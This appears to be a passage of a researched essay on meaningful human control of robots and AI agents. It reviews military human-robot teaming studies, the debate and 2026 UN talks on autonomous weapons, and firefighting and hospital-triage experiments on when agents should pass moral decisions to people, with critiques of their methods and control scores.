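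The fictional mission was set in a country called Maresland, where an explosion had hit a block of flats. Nobody knew whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team had to find and rescue victims, while another covertly gathered intelligence on possible attackers and tried to prevent a second attack. Each team had three soldiers and five robots. The scenario included robots working out of sight, searching a house, helping to decide which victims needed care first, and losing their network connection.

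Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality, walking through it on a treadmill. Several said that control was important but should not increase their workload, as having to approve many of the robot's actions would. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to be sure that a robot they could see was not an enemy's. In response, the researchers added requirements that the next design limit communication and keep soldiers aware of where the robots were and what they were doing.

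These requirements conflict to some extent, because soldiers need information to stay aware of a robot, but following that information takes attention. The researchers suggested more prior control to reduce communication. But the soldiers pointed out that missions seldom go entirely to plan, and prior control works worst when events depart from the plan. The researchers' partial answer was to prepare detailed "what if" scenarios, with instructions for the robot in each.

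A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake in the mission. They discussed conflicts between civilians' safety and their own, and between speed and care. One soldier said they would always put care first. The group wanted robots in a supporting role and thought that deciding which victims to treat first required human judgement. They also noticed that the robot, whose viewpoint was only 70 centimetres above the ground, could miss victims whom a standing person would see. They pointed out that it could not arrest anyone, and that an enemy who spotted it would know that more troops were probably near.

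The soldiers saw trust as a condition for control. They expected it to grow slowly as robots improved and people gained experience with them, but said it could disappear quickly: "trust comes on foot but goes on horseback". They therefore valued training in which soldiers would get to know the robots and the robots would learn about the soldiers, which is a form of co-learning. But control also requires trust calibration, because a soldier who trusts an unreliable robot may wrongly feel in control.

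A study with eight participants can reveal problems that designers have overlooked, but not how common those problems are or whether a particular design gives people more control. The researchers had not yet committed to any team design pattern, and they had no second design or ordinary human team for comparison. The chapter also reports no test of the improved design. It therefore offers only weak support for the researchers' hope that this way of designing can secure meaningful human control without making a mission less effective.

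### A ban, or limits on where robots may act

In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues object to such a general ban for several reasons. Inspectors can detect an illegal chemical in a weapon, but meaningful human control is a relation between people, technology and context, so its absence is much harder to prove. A vague ban could weaken the armed forces that obey it. It could also lead to deaths, for example if soldiers had to enter a line of fire because a robot did not meet the requirement in every conceivable situation.

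They propose restricting autonomy to specified contexts instead. Armies might use armed land robots on open battlefields but not in cities, where civilians are more likely to be present. Their model is Goalkeeper, a naval defence system that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open water against high-speed missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The conditions in which a system's behaviour is morally acceptable form its "moral operational design domain". There may be no such conditions for systems that can do great harm and are too unpredictable to control, and the authors accept that this amounts to a complete ban on those systems.

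Goalkeeper is an unusually easy case. Engineers developed it in the 1970s without AI, as Schraagen points out, and it targets objects rather than people. Its operators supervise it and can physically disable it. Even so, it will destroy a friendly target that matches its criteria. A robot on a battlefield would face harder problems, such as soldiers trying to surrender or civilians fleeing a nearby town. Limits on the context in which a robot may be used may also be hard to enforce. Outsiders might see where an army uses a robot, but they couldn't necessarily tell whether it was in autonomous mode.

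The campaign Stop Killer Robots calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force" in a statement that accompanies its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. It objects to "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of human value by technology, and warns that autonomous weapons could reinforce racial bias. Better sensors and narrower missions might reduce mistakes, but they do not address dehumanisation, because a machine that kills the right person still treats that person as data. This is a reason to distinguish machines that shoot at missiles from machines that shoot at people.

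Opponents also argue that these weapons leave nobody accountable and violate the law of war. They add that working software is easy to copy to hundreds of thousands of drones, which could let terrorists carry out targeted mass killings. Schraagen replies that the technology may never work well enough, because drones that succeed in peacetime tests may fail in the chaos of war. But Schraagen also cites a report that Ukraine had already used drones in autonomous attack mode. Activists say that armed forces have used such drones in a few conflict zones but not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners therefore want a treaty before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

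The states party to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took a small step in that direction in Geneva on 21 November 2026, when they agreed to spend the next two years developing rules but left open whether these will be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The conference chair described the outcome as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

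*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a treaty supporter's account, describes how the wording became weaker overnight. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block binding rules. Some observers therefore want countries to consider a separate process. Whichever forum they use, negotiators will face the problem of defining when a machine makes a decision and when it only carries one out, which the TNO researchers encountered with the mine and the unmanned vessel.

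### More capable machines

Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that machines cannot perform moral tasks as people do, because they lack our evolutionary background and cannot appreciate the emotional impact of a decision. Yet they allow an exception to their own definition of meaningful human control. A machine that makes moral decisions alone could count as being under such control if all the values in its moral model come from people, because one might then regard its decisions as indirectly under human control. They add that this indirect control may be the only feasible form of prior control for highly capable machines in complex situations.

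An earlier framework from TNO, by Elands, Huizing and colleagues, relies on this indirect control. Lawmakers express society's ethical goals as a mathematical function that gives each goal a weight, and the commander adds the goals of the mission. The system then calculates the best course of action. This moves difficult moral choices from commanders under pressure to lawmakers who have time to debate them in public. The commander can still veto the system's plan or abort the mission. But anyone who overrides the plan is accountable for disregarding the limits set by lawmakers or military authorities, and may have to justify the decision to judicial authorities. That could make a commander reluctant to overrule the machine even when it is wrong.

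In their 2025 follow-up, van Diggelen and colleagues instead propose teamwork for situations too complex to plan in advance. People and robots would coordinate when necessary and work without contact when possible. People would need justified trust in the robots, which takes time to develop. The authors considered this form of control "not yet feasible", partly because language models were not good enough at teamwork. Better models may remove that obstacle, but soldiers would still need experience with a particular robot to know when to trust it.

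The 2023 chapter excludes artificial general intelligence. It predicts that such systems would create unprecedented control problems, but says it is unclear whether, when and in what form they would appear. The omission matters more now that general-purpose models can do a wide range of skilled work. The chapter's approach depends on specifying where a system may operate and predicting what it will do there. That is feasible for a gun that fires at missiles over open water, but much harder for a system that can devise its own ways to reach a goal.

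## Which decisions a firefighting robot should leave to people

Disaster response raises the question of human control without the complication of weapons. Neerincx took part in TRADR, a European project (2013–2017) that built teams of ground robots and drones to help rescue workers. Its software saved the maps and observations from each mission so that later shifts could build on them. In September 2016, about a week after an earthquake wrecked the Italian town of Amatrice, the national fire service asked the project for 3D models of two partly collapsed churches. People steered the robots and drones remotely.

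The Rotterdam fire brigade sends robots with a fire hose, thermal cameras and gas sensors into buildings that are too dangerous for its crews. Firefighters mostly drive them by remote control, which makes it clear who decides. But steering by camera through smoke is hard, so people in the field want robots that can do more by themselves. Operators don't always welcome that autonomy. In a field study Verhagen describes, they could direct a semi-autonomous robot with short spoken commands, but they soon went back to driving it by hand. The researchers suspected that the operators didn't trust the robot because it revealed too little about its behaviour.

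A more independent robot would also face moral decisions, such as whether to keep firefighters out of a building if that means a victim will die. In one proposal, *dynamic task allocation*, the robot estimates each situation's moral sensitivity, which is how strongly it bears on people's welfare, rights and values. The robot makes the less sensitive decisions itself and passes the others to a person, who can change this division at any time. The person therefore also has to notice when the robot has kept a decision it should have passed on.

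### How to measure control

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, propose a way to score the second job. It applies to the decisions that the robot keeps for itself:

| | The person takes over | The person leaves it to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The situation is not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

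Suppose a robot keeps 30 decisions, 10 of which it should have passed to its operator. If the operator takes back 6 of those 10, the hit rate is 60%. If the operator also takes back 6 harmless decisions, only half of the takeovers were necessary.

The researchers put this scheme to a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control, from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. Two said that the hit rate matters for control and that unnecessary takeovers hardly matter. But an operator who took back every decision would have a perfect hit rate and no relief from work, and overload itself causes misses. All five regarded misses due to overload as a sign that control was lacking. Misses due to ignorance were less clear-cut. One expert argued that an operator who had no means of knowing that a situation was sensitive should not be held responsible, which raises the question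 of whether the designer should be.

The experts warned against judging control by results alone, since a person in full control can still make a bad decision. They preferred to treat control as a matter of degree, and most saw value in the *cascade approach*, which other researchers had developed for self-driving cars. It scores the tracing condition, which requires that someone understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The original version has four aspects. In their later experiment, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman divided one of these in two and scored five:

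- how well people felt able to exercise control, for instance without too much time pressure
- how much they knew about the situation
- how well they understood the agent
- whether they took over at the right moments
- how far they considered themselves morally responsible

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest becomes the final score. Someone with 0.9 on four aspects and 0.4 on the fifth gets 0.4. The reasoning is that an operator who knows everything about a fire but doesn't understand the robot is not really in control of it. But a big improvement in any other aspect leaves the final score unchanged, so the experts wanted to see all the separate scores. They also rejected the idea of a pass mark.

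### Two tests in a simulated hospital

Colleagues of Neerincx at TNO had meanwhile studied human control in another emergency, a pandemic with too few hospital beds. In two studies that did not involve Neerincx, a person and an agent assigned fictitious patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home. Both studies compared three arrangements: the agent advised and the person decided, the two divided the patients between them, or the agent decided for every patient using guidelines and values it had received beforehand.

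Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven health professionals for *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*. Six had tried all three arrangements, and the seventh missed the shared one because of technical problems. The professionals felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's, although the researchers had told them they were responsible for both. When they shared the patients with the agent, most found it hard to keep an overview. They could not ignore the agent's patients, because the agent might give one of those patients the last intensive care bed. They liked being able to overrule the agent, and felt they had no control when it decided alone, even though it was applying values they had given it.

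The agents could explain their decisions, but the professionals seldom had time to read the explanations. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one of them said. The professionals also trusted the agent's advice more than they should have. The researchers had derived it from the choices of ten people without medical expertise, but the professionals thought it reflected what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

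Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar simulation with 21 lay people and measured control in three ways. They asked participants how much control they had felt, and checked the decisions against ethical guidelines and against each participant's own moral values. Only adherence to the guidelines differed clearly between the arrangements, and participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly. Decisions followed the guidelines most often when person and agent divided the patients. Decisions the agent made alone did not follow them significantly more often than decisions people made without an agent.

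Before working with the agents, participants answered questions meant to measure their moral values, such as whether a patient's age, gender, family or profession should count. Their answers bore no relation to their later decisions. The researchers say this was because the questions were too abstract to make people reflect.

Even the measure that worked has a weakness, because an experienced ambulance nurse had judged every possible decision in advance, one patient at a time and without knowing how many beds would be free. A participant could therefore lose points for keeping the last bed for someone sicker. Van den Bosch and colleagues also acknowledge that a team can follow guidelines by coincidence, without anyone controlling it.

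They nevertheless conclude that their measures of felt control were sensitive enough to detect differences. The differences were in how engaging and believable people found the task and how much of a moral burden they felt. That burden was lightest when the agent made all the decisions. This relieves people, but meaningful human control requires them to keep feeling responsible for what the agent does.

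### A formula for moral sensitivity

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested dynamic task allocation in a simulated fire, which required an agent that could estimate moral sensitivity. Rotterdam firefighters told them which features of a fire matter most, and 54 people then rated how morally sensitive they found various situations. The researchers used these ratings to derive a formula for each of four decisions: whether to search for victims or fight the fire, whether to extinguish a burning room or evacuate it first, whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue a badly injured victim.

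The formula for a rescue, on a scale from 0 to 6, is

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050 × *R* − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire)

where *M* is the moral sensitivity and *R* is the number of minutes before the building collapses. If the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the fire, the last two terms drop out. The score then rises by half a point for every ten minutes that pass.

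The researchers built two agents that used the same formulas but handed over at different points. The less autonomous agent passed a decision to the person when the score exceeded 3.5, and the more autonomous one when it exceeded 5.0. For a rescue in a hot building with the victim far from the fire, this gives:

| Minutes to collapse | Moral sensitivity | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
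|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Decides itself | Decides itself |
| 40 | 4.47 | Passes the decision on | Decides itself |
| 20 | 5.47 | Passes the decision on | Passes the decision on |

The agents differ only in the middle case. (The first row is just arithmetic, because in the game the temperature did not pass the safety threshold until 50 minutes before collapse.)

The researchers chose 3.5 and 5.0 because they are about equally far from 4.2, which they treated as the appropriate point for handing a decision over. The people who rated the situations also rated how comfortable they would be with an agent making the decision, from −3 to +3. Their comfort fell as moral sensitivity rose, and turned negative at 4.2. In the rescue example, the moral sensitivity score reaches 4.2 about 45 minutes before collapse, but the more autonomous agent keeps the decision until about 29 minutes before,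 so for about 16 minutes it makes a decision that people would, on average, be uncomfortable leaving to it.

The formulas use people's ratings to estimate how much people think is morally at stake, not which choice is right. Some of the results are odd. A rescue scores as less morally sensitive when the victim is close to the fire, for no obvious reason. In the formula for choosing between searching and firefighting, one known victim adds 4.63 points while each minute before collapse adds only 0.002, so the score depends almost entirely on whether anyone is inside.

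### Seventy-two people and two agents

Seventy-two people, recruited from the researchers' university and personal contacts, each played two games, one with each agent. In each game, they had up to 15 minutes to rescue victims from a burning building with 14 offices. The agent searched, put out fires and announced who would make each decision, and the participant could always reverse that assignment.

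Both agents described the situation, the options and the moral sensitivity score. One group of participants got only this information. A second group also saw a chart of how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the score. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written beforehand.

The less autonomous agent passed 70.62% of decisions to people and the more autonomous one 18.58%. Only 52.78% of participants (38 people) noticed a difference. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to a more autonomous agent. The stated preferences are weak evidence for this, because fewer than a third of all participants said they preferred the less autonomous agent, but other results also support it. People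 agreed more with how the less autonomous agent divided decisions, and overrode it less. They also rated it higher on moral qualities such as sincerity (5.81 against 5.44 out of 7), though their trust in the two agents' competence did not differ significantly.

The average control score was 50.58% with the less autonomous agent and 46.90% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The weakest aspect was most often people's understanding of the agent.

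When the more autonomous agent kept a decision at or above the comfort line, people took it back only 26.99% of the time on average. The researchers infer that participants struggled to act on their responsibility, but some may not have wanted to take over. In interviews, those who did not intervene mostly said they found the agents competent, predictable and ethical. A miss in this experiment means a participant accepted something that would have made other people uncomfortable, which is not quite the same as failing to notice a moral problem.

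Explanations of consequences led people to take over more often than either alternative did. With the more autonomous agent, the effect grew once moral sensitivity passed 4.1, while takeovers in the other two groups stayed about level. In the insulin experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow an agent's advice, but here an explanation that drew attention to what might go wrong made them less willing to leave decisions to the agent. However, the overall association between explanation type and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, where 1 is a perfect association).

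Explaining consequences did not significantly raise the control score (p = 0.17). One likely reason is that taking over more decisions is more work. In the group that saw consequences, the weakest aspect of control was less often the timing of takeovers and more often people's sense of being able to exercise control. The explanations seem to have helped with timing but weakened that sense of control. There is also no evidence that the additional takeovers saved anyone, because most participants rescued all the victims whichever agent and explanation they had.

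### Did people really have more control?

The difference in control scores partly results from how the researchers calculated them. One of the five aspects, the timing of takeovers, penalises people for leaving a decision above the comfort line to the agent. The less autonomous agent passed every decision above 3.5 to people, so they never had to take one over. With the more autonomous agent, people often needed to take over such decisions and usually failed to. Timing was the weakest aspect in 18.92% of cases with the more autonomous agent and in 1.37% with the other. Comparing the scores without this aspect would show whether people also had better control in other respects.

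A designer could reply that this is the advantage of the less autonomous agent. If people are bad at taking decisions back, it is safer to give them the decisions in the first place. That is a good argument for a low threshold, but it follows from the finding that people took back only about a quarter of the decisions they were supposed to, and doesn't require a control score.

The score also penalises unnecessary takeovers, which two experts in the focus group had considered unimportant. Someone who takes over a decision just below the comfort line out of caution loses points.

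Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that where to draw the comfort line is a judgement, because no objective point marks when a decision becomes too sensitive for a machine. They expect that moving the line would change little. Still, comfort is a questionable guide to who should decide, because how comfortable people are with a machine making a decision may not match how well it makes that decision. The line could also shift as people get used to capable AI.

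Most participants were between 25 and 34 and had a master's degree, and they were playing a game. Fire officers know much more about burning buildings and would be held responsible for a death, so they might take over from the robot more often. But they might also be busier and take over less. Results were similarly mixed in the triage study, where health professionals wanted to make as many decisions as possible but sometimes relied too much on the agent under pressure.

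### Trying it with a robot

Verhagen's thesis also describes a physical robot system called TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching). Firefighters had said they most wanted robots that could find their own way, but that they wanted to keep explicit control. They were content to identify victims and doors themselves. With TEAMS, the operator marks victims, doors and obstacles on a map. The robot then scores every spot within its range using 22 rules based on firefighters' knowledge. For example, a spot scores very high if the robot can reach it quickly and it is close to both a door and a victim. The robot proposes the three best destinations, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there.

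The researchers compared this with ordinary remote control, using a small research robot in a mock building. Moving boxes served as walls and waste bins with sad faces as victims, and they blurred the camera image to imitate smoke. Four people tried both systems:

| Median result | Remote control | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

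These four people found driving by hand frustrating and appreciated TEAMS, although they located fewer than half as many victims with it. Another 26 people only watched videos of the two systems. They expected TEAMS to be more work and harder to use, and preferred remote control. A fire service expert who saw the same videos favoured TEAMS, but wanted the option to take full manual control.

Verhagen concludes that videos are a poor way for lay people to assess this kind of teamwork, since viewers don't experience how hard the robot is to steer. That is plausible and fits the expert's more favourable view. But the videos also showed that mapping the same half of the building took about two thirds longer with TEAMS. Without the ratings of the videos, the case for TEAMS rests on the opinions of five people, and the four who used it did better with remote control in the respect that matters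 most in a fire. Practice and better hardware might change that. The researchers have not yet tried TEAMS on a fire brigade's robot or at one of its test sites.

TEAMS does not estimate moral sensitivity or pass moral decisions to people. Its choice of destinations still matters morally, because a victim in a room that the robot doesn't propose has to wait. One participant complained that "you cannot choose the targets". The operator makes the final choice, but only among three options that the rules have already selected. In the terms of the military research, the people who wrote the rules exercise prior control over where the search can go next.

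In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), Verhagen, Neerincx and two colleagues criticize how their own field does research. They complain that researchers keep building new simulations instead of reusing old ones. Most of the test environments in a review they cite had been used in only one or two studies. Researchers have not agreed on what a good experiment requires, and their work is only weakly connected to practice. Few studies involve several people and several machines, although real emergencies usually do.

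The 2021 triage study and the firefighting experiment used the same software package but measured control differently, so nobody can tell whether the doctors had more control than the firefighters. Verhagen and colleagues propose a common classification of tasks, a library of team design patterns, standard templates for describing studies, and simulations with interchangeable parts. They have started by publishing their firefighting simulation, in which other researchers can change the agent's autonomy and explanations. Another group could use it to repeat the experiment with experienced fire officers.
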